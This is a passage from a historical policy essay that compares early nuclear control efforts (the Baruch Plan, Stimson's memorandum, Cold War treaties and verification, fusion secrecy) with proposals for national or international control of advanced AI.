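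It is hard to know how much Molotov's proposal was worth. The new bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Molotov raised the idea because the Americans were gaining an advantage over him in the debate, so it could easily have been a tactic. But the commission voted on the American plan about seven weeks later, and nobody found out how much access Stalin would have allowed.

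### How much would the United States give up?

By April 1946 the US Army had discharged nearly seven million people, while large Soviet forces remained in Europe. According to OSTI, American leaders would not give up the bomb without adequate controls because they saw it as their protection against those forces. The US lead in nuclear weapons was harder to trade away because it made up for a large disadvantage in troops.

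Officials also thought they had plenty of time. Groves usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, though two senior science advisers had guessed three or four. A government that expects to stay ahead for decades loses little by letting talks fail. Zaidi and Dafoe say historians mostly conclude that Baruch and his team preferred no deal to further concessions, and so did not try harder to reach agreement. Truman had lost interest by mid-1946, and his administration then kept the talks going for propaganda. The United States made bombs throughout the talks, and that summer Congress banned the exchange of industrial atomic information until it was satisfied with the safeguards.

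Baruch's stand on the veto is further evidence that he was not looking hard for a compromise. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all pointed out that the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious punishment would be war, and the other signatories could go to war regardless of what the Security Council did. But Baruch had told the public that the issue was vital, which left him little room to compromise. His position on the veto was also the only part of his plan that Gromyko attacked directly in his first reply.

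Some Americans were sincere about international control. Zaidi and Dafoe find every sign that the people who wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal report believed it could work. Byrnes had first hoped to use the atomic monopoly as leverage, but came to favor cooperation in late 1945 after seeing that the monopoly wasn't helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. This weakens the case for negotiating from strength over AI, because Byrnes gained very little from a stronger position than any AI leader is likely to have.

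Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. That seems right, but it limits what the case can prove. The Baruch Plan shows that a government with a monopoly may offer to share it, but we can't tell from this case whether a fairer offer would have worked with a rival that had not already made up its mind.

### Lessons for AI

Because the Baruch Plan is a single case, Zaidi and Dafoe put less weight on its outcome than on how officials behaved along the way. They rely mostly on American sources, since historians have written much less about the Soviet side. One of their more hopeful findings is that a radical proposal can become official policy when a technology is frightening enough and ordinary politics seems to have failed. Hard-headed defenders of the national interest may also back such a proposal, and their support can be crucial,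 but they tend to abandon it quickly, as Truman and Baruch did.

The evidence on secrecy bears most directly on a national AI project. Groves controlled the information, so he could win arguments by telling opponents that they didn't know the facts. Few people could judge his forecast of a long monopoly, because it depended partly on his secret uranium purchases. The secrecy also misled his own government. In January 1946 military planners drew up a war plan that assumed 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven. Truman was shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were. An AI project that kept its progress from most of the government could leave a president just as badly informed about the country's lead when negotiating with other countries.

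In their view, better policymaking would not have saved the plan. They think success would have needed a very different world, such as one in which Stalin died in 1945, the two countries had fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia, or their leaders feared an arms race far more. Their other possibilities include an American attack or threat, which might have stopped the Soviet programme. Another, close to the reverse of negotiating from strength, is that the two countries might have had equal nuclear and conventional power, which would have made it easier to find a bargain that required similar sacrifices from each side.

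Zaidi and Dafoe also list ways AI differs from the bomb that would make joint control harder. Private companies build AI, it already has great commercial value, its dangers are harder to picture than a ruined city, and it is probably harder to monitor. A country that can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, but countries may keep benefiting from more capable AI without any obvious limit. However, Zaidi and Dafoe think today's great powers know more about each other and have less sharply opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union did. They also described AI in 2021 as more open and international than atomic science, though this is less true now that China restricts its researchers' travel and American companies hold back some of their strongest models.

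ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* reads the failure as proof that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit. That fits what Gromyko said in public, but the Soviet Union also had reason to object to the particular terms. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post about superintelligence, suggests that even the best people, negotiating in the best of faith, can fail to reach an agreement. The Acheson–Lilienthal group may fit that description, but by the second half of 1946 neither government did.

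Signore Galilei also suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than giving one body a monopoly over a dangerous technology. This suggestion is more convincing, because Gromyko condemned ownership by the Authority more strongly than any other part of the American plan. For AI, it would mean leaving the laboratories under national or private ownership and checking what they do. Lilienthal's board thought this arrangement would fail for atomic energy.

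## Could the atomic bomb have been shared under other choices?

Stalin's crash programme was already ten months old when Baruch presented his plan, so even a fairer plan might have changed nothing. The choices American leaders made between 1943 and 1945 are a better test of whether secrecy caused international control to fail or rivalry would have caused it to fail anyway. In those years the physicist Niels Bohr and Secretary of War Henry Stimson urged the White House to approach Moscow directly, but neither Roosevelt nor Truman did so in the way they proposed.

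### The Quebec Agreement and Bohr's appeal

The Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Aschenbrenner's model for an alliance of democracies, set rules for how Britain and the United States could use the bomb. Each country also promised not to give anyone else information about it without the other's consent. Roosevelt's agreement to share with Britain therefore also committed him to keeping the secret from the Soviet Union, another wartime ally, unless Britain consented.

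*Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945* (Bernstein, 1975) explains that two of Roosevelt's science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, opposed a close partnership with Britain, partly because they thought Britain was contributing little. They also expected Churchill to resist any approach to Moscow, which would make international control impossible. The agreement gave Churchill a formal right to do so.

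The Danish physicist Niels Bohr learned of the project after he escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943. He wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union about it and start talks on control while the three countries were still allies. In his *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950), he quotes his warning, written for Roosevelt in July 1944, that any temporary advantage "may be outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security". By March 1945 he also argued that every major industrial and military enterprise would have to be open to international control. Zaidi and Dafoe note that his 1944 plan lacked specifics on stages, verification, and what would happen to existing facilities and weapons.

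Churchill rebuffed Bohr in May 1944, but Roosevelt was charming. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and an old friend of the president, reported that Roosevelt had said the problem "worried him to death". Bohr left the White House on 26 August believing he had won Roosevelt over. Less than a month later, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, the two leaders signed a memorandum on the project, which the British code-named Tube Alloys. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), they refused to tell the world about the project with a view to an international agreement, and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities.

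Bernstein thinks Roosevelt was only humouring his visitors. Roosevelt never discussed Bohr's plan with any adviser, and he asked for an investigation into how Frankfurter had learned about the bomb. His advisers also knew little about his own plans. In a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), published by Atomic Archive, Bush complained that the president had settled post-war relations with Britain without consulting the Americans who had studied the matter. Within days, Bush and Conant proposed a less sweeping scheme to Secretary of War Henry Stimson, under which the United States would publish the science, keep manufacturing and military details secret, and accept international inspection.

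Telling Stalin that the project existed would have revealed very little. Stimson had warned Roosevelt in September 1943 that spies were already sending information to Russia. Bernstein suspects that the Americans kept quiet because an official announcement would have led the Soviets to ask questions and then demand a share, whereas Moscow could not raise the subject first without admitting to spying. In an early version of negotiating from strength, Stimson told Roosevelt on 31 December 1944 that he wanted "a real quid pro quo" before sharing anything, and the president said he thought he agreed.

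### The Franck Report

In June 1945 a committee of seven Manhattan Project scientists, chaired by James Franck, warned that the United States could not keep its discoveries secret indefinitely and that an arms race would follow. Instead of dropping the bomb on Japan, they wanted the government to demonstrate it in a desert or on a barren island in front of observers from other countries, to warn the world and encourage it to set up controls. Their alternative was to keep the bomb secret for as long as possible, which might give the United States several more years to build up its arsenal before others started. Unlike the demonstration, this would not have brought other countries in early.

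Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. Four days later the project's scientific advisory panel, which included Oppenheimer, recommended using the bomb against Japan. In Exploring American Histories' *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons, June 16, 1945* (1945), the panel also says the first use should promote "a satisfactory adjustment of our international relations". So both groups of scientists were thinking about the post-war world but drew opposite conclusions. On 21 June, Truman's Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up to advise on atomic policy, decided there was no alternative to using the bomb.

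Senior officials mostly expected the bomb to improve their position with Moscow. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves (1945) argued in April that a continuing American lead would greatly increase the chances of world peace. Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, wanted to push ahead alone and use the monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable, according to OSTI. In July, Stimson still hoped to use the American head start to press for political reform in the Soviet Union.

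### Stimson's direct approach

Stimson changed his mind after Hiroshima. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), dated 11 September, he wrote that demanding internal reforms from the Soviets would cause so much resentment that the reforms would become less likely. He also worried that if the Americans kept negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", Soviet suspicion would grow and Moscow would try harder to build its own bomb.

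Stimson proposed that the United States, after talking to the British, make an offer directly to Moscow. The United States would stop improving and making bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. It would impound its existing bombs on American soil if all three governments agreed that none would use one without the consent of the others. This would, in effect, have extended the consent clause of the Quebec Agreement to Stalin. The three governments might also share the commercial benefits of atomic energy. France and China could join later, and the United Nations after them.

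Stimson's proposal was a much better offer to Moscow than Baruch's. American production would stop at the start of the process instead of near the end, and the Soviet Union would not have to reveal its uranium first. It included no provision for inspection, however, so Stalin could have accepted and carried on in secret, and his acceptance would not have proved much about Soviet intentions. Stimson admitted that the Soviets might get the bomb "a little sooner", but he thought it mattered less whether they took four years or twenty than whether they were willing partners when they succeeded. The risk was probably tolerable, because the United States would still have had its impounded bombs if he was wrong.

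Truman's cabinet discussed the proposal on 21 September. Robert Patterson, who was about to succeed Stimson, supported it afterwards in his *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. He argued that the American monopoly would last at most twenty years and that policy should start from that fact. He also pointed out that Stimson was not proposing to tell the Soviets how to make the weapon. Acheson and Wallace were also in favour. Navy Secretary James Forrestal led the opposition, arguing that the bomb belonged to the American people and that the Soviets had not earned that kind of trust.

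Byrnes also opposed the idea, and that month in London he tried using the bomb as leverage instead. When Molotov asked whether he had an atomic bomb in his pocket, Byrnes replied that Southerners carried their artillery on the hip, and that he would pull out a bomb if Molotov didn't stop stalling. Molotov laughed, but the conference failed. In November the American ambassador in Moscow reported that the bomb must have revived the Soviets' "old feeling of insecurity". Bernstein allows that the bomb may have won some concessions, such as the postponement of an election in Bulgaria, but these were small given that the United States had a nuclear monopoly.

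Truman approached Britain and Canada first, and the three governments then proposed the UN commission. Stimson had advised against this approach because he expected Moscow to take little notice of a general international scheme. The American position was still fairly flexible in December 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a State Department plan from that month that allowed work on one stage of control to begin before the previous stage was complete, but Baruch's later plan was stricter.

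In early 1946 the columnist Drew Pearson revealed that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had penetrated the Manhattan Project. The historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko suspect that the head of the FBI leaked the story to stop international control, according to Carew's (2009) review of their book, *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*. They think the public anger made it politically impossible for Truman to look accommodating, and that he appointed Baruch as a way out.

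### What the Soviet programme was doing

The table sets these decisions beside Soviet progress on the bomb.

| Date | American decisions | Soviet programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1942–1943 | Roosevelt restricts exchanges with Britain, then signs the Quebec Agreement | Stalin knows of the American work through spies; a small experimental programme follows |
| September 1944 | Hyde Park memorandum rejects Bohr's idea | Still small; spying continues |
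| June 1945 | Interim Committee reaffirms the use of the bomb after the Franck Report | Still small |
| August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Stalin orders a crash programme |
| September 1945 | Cabinet debates Stimson's memorandum | Crash programme about a month old |
| June–August 1946 | Baruch Plan; Atomic Energy Act | Trouble building a first experimental reactor and separating uranium |
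| August 1949 | UN talks are close to suspension | First bomb test |

Bohr, Bush, Conant and the Franck committee all gave their advice before Stalin committed to a full-scale bomb effort. Stimson gave his a few weeks afterwards, although he could hardly have known that. He wrote that there was some evidence that Soviet work "may have already commenced".

Carew says that Stalin at first saw the bomb as just another weapon, less important than divisions of soldiers. If so, he might have agreed to talks in 1944, thinking he was giving up little. He might equally have seen no reason to admit inspectors over a weapon that didn't impress him. Zaidi and Dafoe add that Stalin saw "scientific exchange" with the Americans as a way to get information out of them. Bohr's timing was better than anyone else's, but he asked for an openness that Stalin never allowed in any field.

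American secrecy did not prevent any of this. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after it began serious work on one, at the low end of Stimson's range. Groves, the strictest guardian of the secret, supported publishing an official account of how the Americans had made the bomb because he thought it would be of little use to the Soviets. The Soviet secret police had the account translated and printed 30,000 copies.

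### A secrecy law that shut out Britain

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, about seven weeks after Baruch's speech. The Act created a category of information called "restricted data", which covered the design and use of atomic weapons, the production of bomb material, and the use of that material to generate power. Information normally becomes secret when an official decides to classify it, but restricted data was secret from the moment it existed, whoever had thought of it, until the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing it would do no harm.

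Congress also barred exchanges with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until it had declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards were in place. It made no exception for Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Roosevelt and Churchill had promised at Hyde Park that full collaboration would continue after the war "unless and until terminated by joint agreement", but Congress ended it without asking the British.

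Most members of Congress did not know they were breaking a promise. Bernstein says Truman, like Roosevelt, hid even the size of the partnership from them. Someone had misfiled the American copy of the Hyde Park memorandum because of its code name, and officials learned its terms only when the British sent another copy in June 1945. A secret agreement has few defenders when a legislature debates the subject. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in October 1952, and close nuclear cooperation resumed only in 1958.

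Britain's exclusion is the clearest evidence in the episode that a national project can close off sharing. Britain was a wartime ally with a written promise, so no theory about Stalin can explain why it was shut out. Soviet spying partly explains it, since Klaus Fuchs, a British scientist on the project, was passing secrets to Moscow. But his role was not yet public when the Act passed, and the law kept out every British scientist, not only those under suspicion.

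The case counts against blaming military control in particular, because the Act took atomic energy away from the army and gave it to a civilian commission. Many of the scientists who wanted international control had campaigned for that change, and Zaidi and Dafoe think the campaign left them less time and energy for international control. A civilian AI project, such as the one Chessen and Martell want, could end up just as closed if frightened legislators wrote its secrecy rules.

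### What historians disagree about

Bernstein emphasizes American policy. Using the diaries and memoranda of Stimson, Bush and others, he shows that Roosevelt repeatedly excluded the Soviet Union when he could have done otherwise. He doubts that Roosevelt would have acted very differently had he lived. Truman inherited the policy and had little incentive to question it, because voters might have punished him for sharing a weapon that had cost $2 billion. Bernstein calls wartime atomic policy one of several "missed opportunities" to test whether the two countries could cooperate. Larry Gerber's 1982 work on the Baruch Plan also focuses on the American side. James Chace goes further in an essay reposted as Omnilogy's *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020), arguing that Stimson's and Acheson's approach might well have produced an agreement that checked the spread of nuclear weapons.

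The evidence from Moscow is less encouraging. According to another review titled *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (Times Higher Education, 2009), "there were no Henry Stimsons in Moscow". Holloway's account for the Wilson Center relies on Stalin's cables, and Craig and Radchenko also use Soviet archives.

Craig and Radchenko mainly argue that the bomb was so dangerous that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could accept even a 1 percent chance that the other was cheating. This argument does not depend on Stalin's character. Only total cooperation, not partial measures, would have been safe, and these two governments were about the least likely in the world to attempt it. By contrast, in Katzke and Futerman's table for the trust dilemma, each country needs to be only 11 percent sure of the other.

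The 1 percent standard makes sense for 1946, when the United States had only a handful of bombs and a country that had secretly built ten could have overtaken everyone else. It makes less sense once each side has thousands, because ten more would hardly matter. Partial agreements may therefore have been hardest to reach when countries had the least to give up. Carew complains more generally that the book relies too much on speculation about motives, which is a fair warning about any argument over what Stalin might have done, including Chace's.

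The two camps are closer than they look. Bernstein claims only that American restraint might have led to "an uneasy truce" with less fear on both sides, not that it would have saved the wartime alliance. According to Skorobogatov, Craig and Radchenko's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* traces the first signs of the split to the secrecy decision of August 1943. On this evidence, rivalry would probably have prevented joint control whatever Washington did. Less secrecy might still have achieved something smaller, such as a temporary halt in production or a few years of less frantic competition, but nobody tried hard enough to find out.

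### What the case can show about AI

We can use the history of the bomb to compare approaching a rival early with approaching it late, but not to judge whether private AI companies would share more readily than a government project. There was no private bomb project in the 1940s, and every choice described here was about how to run a national one.

That comparison slightly favours approaching China early. If China is not yet racing to superintelligence, a new American project would be closer to the situation in 1944 than in 1946, and Washington could raise internationalization with Beijing before it had committed itself to catching up. If Chinese spies are already inside the American labs, an official approach would also reveal less than it seems to. But Roosevelt never made the approach to Stalin that Bohr proposed, so we don't know how it would have turned out, and the Chinese government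 of 2026 differs from Stalin's.

The lesson about allies is firmer because it rests on something that happened. Within three years, Congress overrode the partnership that Aschenbrenner takes as his model. An ally that wanted a lasting share in an American AI project would need Congress to approve the terms openly, or would have to keep control of something the project needed. Britain's role in the effort to control the world's uranium was not enough to keep it in the partnership. The Dutch and Taiwanese hold on chipmaking might give them more leverage, as long as the United States still depended on it.

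Unlike the Manhattan Project, American AI companies also have paying customers in allied countries. The companies would have a commercial reason to lobby against a law that cut those customers off. A government that bought the companies out would remove that source of resistance, unless it kept selling their models abroad.

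## What cooperation did the nuclear arms race allow?

The 1946 talks on joint control had already failed when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and two rival governments now owned nuclear weapons programmes. Washington and Moscow did not agree on any limits to these programmes until 1963, or cap any of their weapons until 1972.

The United States had 9 warheads at the end of 1946 and 170 at the end of 1949, according to the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* estimates that the Soviet Union had none in 1946 and one in 1949. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967, according to a Department of Energy letter (2017). The Soviet stockpile kept growing until 1986, when it passed 40,700, according to Vaynman and Williams's *Nuclear Numbers,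 Then and Now* (2005). The American figures are official, but the Soviet ones are outside estimates, and some put the Soviet peak at 45,000.

The table lists the main steps towards cooperation during those years.

| Step | Years after 1945 | US warheads that year | What it bound states to do | Degree of internationalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms for Peace, 1953 | 8 | 1,169 | Nothing; the US offered help with civilian nuclear technology | None between the rivals |
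| International Atomic Energy Agency, 1957 | 12 | 5,543 | Countries that receive the agency's help let it check that they don't use it for weapons | Contact between the rivals, limits on recipients |
| Hotline, 1963 | 18 | 28,133 | Keep a direct link open between Washington and Moscow | Contact |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 18 | 28,133 | Hold no nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | Limits |
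| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 23 | 29,561 | Nuclear powers don't pass on weapons; other members don't acquire them, and accept inspection; all negotiate towards disarmament | Limits, mostly on other countries |
| SALT I, 1972 | 27 | 26,516 | Freeze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years | Limits |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | 27 | 26,516 | Build missile defences at no more than two sites, with 100 interceptors at each | Limits |
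| INF Treaty, 1987 | 42 | 23,575 | Destroy all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and admit inspectors | Limits |

### Sharing reactors while building bombs

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace at the United Nations in December 1953. The nuclear powers would each give some of their uranium and bomb material to an international agency, which would supply it for medicine, farming and electricity, but none of them would have to stop making weapons. Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the United States could give two or three times as much as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position, so the offer protected the American lead, as Baruch's had.

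The Soviet government wanted a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, but it joined the negotiations in 1955, and the International Atomic Energy Agency began work two years later. Both superpowers had seats on its board. Its store of nuclear material stayed small because countries preferred to deal directly with Washington or Moscow, and its main job became checking that civilian programmes stayed civilian. The two rivals had created a joint institution to oversee the technology they were giving away, but it did not oversee the weapons they were competing to build and had no right to enter American or Soviet weapons plants.

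Aschenbrenner and Amodei both take Atoms for Peace as a model for sharing the benefits of AI. The programme spread the benefits of nuclear technology widely, but it did nothing to slow the arms race. The American stockpile grew from 1,169 warheads at the end of 1953 to 18,638 at the end of 1960. The programme also helped at least one country towards a bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water.

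### Agreement after the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for nearly two weeks the two countries were close to war. Their leaders could barely communicate fast enough. One long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took nearly twelve hours to reach President Kennedy in a form he could read. Eight months later the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, originally a teletype link, and in August 1963 they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

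The crisis made both leaders want an agreement, but they still disagreed on the terms. Diplomats had been negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests since 1958 and had stalled over inspections. Distant instruments could detect explosions in the air fairly reliably, but underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Khrushchev would allow three. The two sides never agreed on a number, so they left underground tests out of the treaty. Both countries carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing it.

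The treaty ended fallout from American and Soviet open-air tests, which was a real gain for public health, but it was modest as arms control. Kennedy also needed his own military's support, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave on condition that the government kept up a vigorous underground testing programme and well-funded weapons laboratories. This is a fairly clear example of a national project's staff and allies limiting what a president could agree to.

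The crisis also gave the Soviet Union a reason to build weapons faster. Khrushchev had backed down partly because the United States was far ahead in long-range weapons, and Soviet officials were determined not to be in that position again. A frightening AI incident could likewise lead governments to sign an agreement on staying in contact within months and still intensify the race.

### Why limits had to wait for parity and satellites

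The United States had roughly five times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1965, but this lead was not enough to secure a treaty limiting Soviet forces in those years. Instead, the two superpowers drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together, which mainly stopped other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The treaty included a promise to negotiate towards disarmament but set no deadline.

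Talks on the superpowers' own long-range weapons began in November 1969, when the Soviet Union was catching up with the United States in land-based missiles. An earlier freeze would have kept the Soviet Union behind, but by 1972 both sides could accept one. SALT I let the Soviet Union keep more missile launchers because the Americans had more bombers and were ahead in putting several warheads on one missile.

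Satellites removed the other main obstacle by letting each government check a treaty without admitting inspectors. The Soviet government had refused foreign inspectors in 1946 and rejected Eisenhower's 1955 proposal to allow flights over each other's territory. From August 1960 American satellites photographed the country anyway, and within about a year they had shown that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than many Americans feared. Soviet satellites soon photographed the United States too. In 1972 the two governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them.

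Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not how many warheads each missile carries. SALT I therefore limited launchers, and the United States and the Soviet Union fitted more warheads to the launchers they had. Outside estimates put the total Soviet stockpile at about 12,000 warheads in 1970 and about 39,000 in 1985. An AI treaty that limited the number of data centres could fail in the same way if developers learned to train much better models in the data centres they already had.

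The ABM Treaty is better evidence for negotiating from strength. The US Senate had narrowly kept an American missile defence programme alive in 1969, and Nixon's officials argued that they needed it as a bargaining chip. Soviet leaders, worried about American technology, agreed to strict limits on defences. The INF Treaty followed a similar course. The Soviet Union had been deploying new missiles aimed at Western Europe, and NATO responded in 1983 by deploying American ones. Soviet negotiators walked out, but four years later Moscow agreed to destroy the whole category of missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in the meantime, so it's hard to say how much the American missiles contributed. In both cases, the United States traded a particular weapon while the overall balance was roughly equal, rather than offering terms to a rival it had already beaten.

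### Measuring each other's explosions

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, 1,846 of them Soviet. Each allowed the other's inspectors to visit its missile bases and to watch the gates of one factory full-time, which was a major change for the Soviet government.

The following year they went further with the Joint Verification Experiment. In 1974 the two governments had agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but the United States had not ratified the treaty. American officials suspected from seismic readings that the Soviets were exceeding the limit. But the hard rock under the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, carried shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, so using Nevada as the standard would overestimate the size of Soviet explosions.

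The two governments also disagreed about how to measure an explosion's power. Soviet scientists preferred seismic readings, which they could take from far away. The Americans preferred a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and how fast the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. Using CORRTEX meant working at the other country's test site, a few metres from a weapons experiment.

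They decided to try both methods on real tests. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. This gave each side data for calibrating its instruments. In 1990 the governments signed detailed rules for checking compliance with the 1974 treaty, which came into force that December.

In 1986, while the Reagan administration was still sceptical, an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences and installed seismometers near Semipalatinsk. These private scientists had much less access than the official teams later did, and no authority to settle a treaty dispute, but they showed that the Soviet government would allow American instruments into the country.

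The experiment suggests that AI rivals can test ways of checking an agreement before they trust each other enough to rely on one. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a verification team that would also work with other countries on common standards, and this team could run such trials. A joint trial might be easier to start than a treaty. For instance, the two governments could test whether outside inspectors can confirm the size of an unimportant training run.

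### US–Russian limits since February 2026

The deepest cuts came at the end of the Cold War, and treaties caused only some of them. The 1991 START I treaty capped each country's deployed arsenal at 6,000 warheads, but it took effect only in December 1994. By then the American stockpile had fallen from 19,008 to 10,979 in three years, largely because President George H. W. Bush had withdrawn thousands of short-range weapons on his own initiative. Gorbachev announced similar steps within days.

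Even the later treaties controlled less than one might infer from their numbers. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, point out that arms control agreements had never required countries to destroy warheads, and had not covered short-range weapons or those in storage. The United States had kept the plutonium cores of nearly 20,000 dismantled warheads.

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. It capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed short-notice inspections. According to To Vima's *New START Nuclear Treaty Set to Expire Raising Global Concerns*, inspections stopped during the COVID pandemic, and Moscow halted them in 2023 over American support for Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

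Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing New START's main limits while the two countries worked on a replacement. According to NTI, an arms control group, Trump first said this sounded "like a good idea", but he later turned it down. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, a period that ended in August. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) says no negotiations are under way with Russia or China. The two largest nuclear powers therefore have no binding limit on the size of their arsenals.

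Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no time frame (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). If the dialogue happens, it will be an agreement to stay in contact, closer to the 1963 hotline than to the 1987 INF Treaty.

Parity is still a problem, now with China. Beijing has consistently refused three-way talks on cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Trump said the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if they stopped building, and he called this "a hard thing" for him to do. But Xi's statement before the meeting left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts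 first, which might be a small opening.

### Did state ownership help?

On one reading, these agreements were possible because states owned the weapons. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the test ban in Moscow in less than two weeks in July 1963. All three governments could comply by ordering their own officials to stop the banned tests. No independent company had a bomb to test or shareholders who would lose money from the ban.

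This is partly true, but cooperation depended mainly on government control over the weapons, which didn't require owning every factory. Private contractors built American missiles, and under the INF Treaty, Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a Utah plant owned by the Hercules company. The US government could offer that access because it bought the plant's missiles and could write the law.

State programmes also weren't as unified as this reading suggests. During the SALT talks, a Soviet general asked the Americans not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the civilians in his own delegation, who weren't supposed to know the details. The negotiators used American figures for both sides. A US president could sign for the whole weapons programme but still needed the approval of the Senate, which never approved SALT II, the 1979 successor to SALT I. A government with enough control to enforce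 a treaty can also order its programme to violate it. The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that broke the ABM Treaty, and admitted this only in 1989.

One could instead conclude that the arms race delayed agreement for decades and ruled out anything deeper than limits. The delays in the table are real, but we can't tell whether they would have been shorter with private nuclear weapons companies, because there weren't any. Stalin's choices also account for much of the early delay.

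The claim about depth is stronger, because the race changed what inspectors could check. In 1946 an international authority could have accounted for nine American bombs. Once each country had made thousands, no inspector could be sure of finding a few dozen hidden ones. The Soviet Union conceded in a 1955 disarmament proposal that countries could evade international control and make atomic weapons in secret. Large arsenals made partial limits safer, but made abolition or joint ownership almost impossible to verify. AI could reach that point sooner, because copying a trained model is far easier than building a warhead.

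After the Soviet Union collapsed, cooperation went beyond arms limits. American programmes helped Russia and other former Soviet republics dismantle weapons, as Vaynman and Williams describe, and for twenty years Russia sold uranium from its warheads as fuel for American power stations. Aschenbrenner could cite this as a winner treating a defeated rival generously, but Washington was also protecting itself, because it feared that a weak Russia would lose track of its bombs. Russia also kept thousands of warheads, enough to deter the United States, whereas China would have no such deterrent under Aschenbrenner's plan.

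## How did secret fusion programmes lead to a shared reactor?

The United States and the Soviet Union began fusion research in separate secret programmes and later designed a reactor together, though they never agreed to own nuclear weapons together. Seven members, including the United States, Russia and China, now own that reactor, ITER, which is under construction in the south of France.

Controlled fusion means forcing light atomic nuclei to join, as they do in the Sun, and using the energy this releases to generate electricity. At first, governments kept the research secret, largely because fusion gives off neutrons, which can turn ordinary uranium into plutonium for bombs.

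### Secrecy followed the research into government laboratories

In Britain, fusion research began in universities and was fairly open. *Fusion Research in the UK 1945* (Hendry and Lawson, 1993) describes how George Thomson, a physicist at Imperial College London, filed a secret patent for a fusion machine in 1946. The full version, a year later, mentioned using the machine to make plutonium. But Thomson would not do secret work at his university, and his students published their results. At Oxford, Peter Thonemann talked freely about his experiments.

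This changed in 1950, after the British government arrested the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs, who knew all about the fusion programme. That November, officials and scientists met at Harwell, the government's atomic research laboratory, and agreed to hide Britain's attempt to produce a controlled fusion reaction. Thomson withdrew a paper he had already submitted. Two researchers at Imperial College changed subject because they did not want to do secret work, which ended one line of experiments. Thonemann's team began moving to Harwell at about the same time, because its experiments had outgrown the university.

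Hendry and Lawson call the secrecy "rather strange" in retrospect. The Americans already knew what the British were doing, and the Soviets had almost certainly heard about it from Fuchs. Thonemann had lectured on the subject in the United States in 1951. But Harwell could still hope to hide how large its programme was becoming. The research became secret as it moved into a government laboratory, a pattern that critics of a national AI project would recognise. However, the Fuchs scandal came at the same time and would probably have tightened the rules even without the move.

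The other two programmes were also secret. Soviet research began in 1950 with the physicists Igor Tamm and Andrei Sakharov, according to Smirnov's *Tokamak foundation in USSR/Russia 1950–1990* (2009). The American programme, Project Sherwood, included work at Princeton, Los Alamos and, from 1952, the new weapons laboratory at Livermore in California.

### Kurchatov's lecture and the end of secrecy

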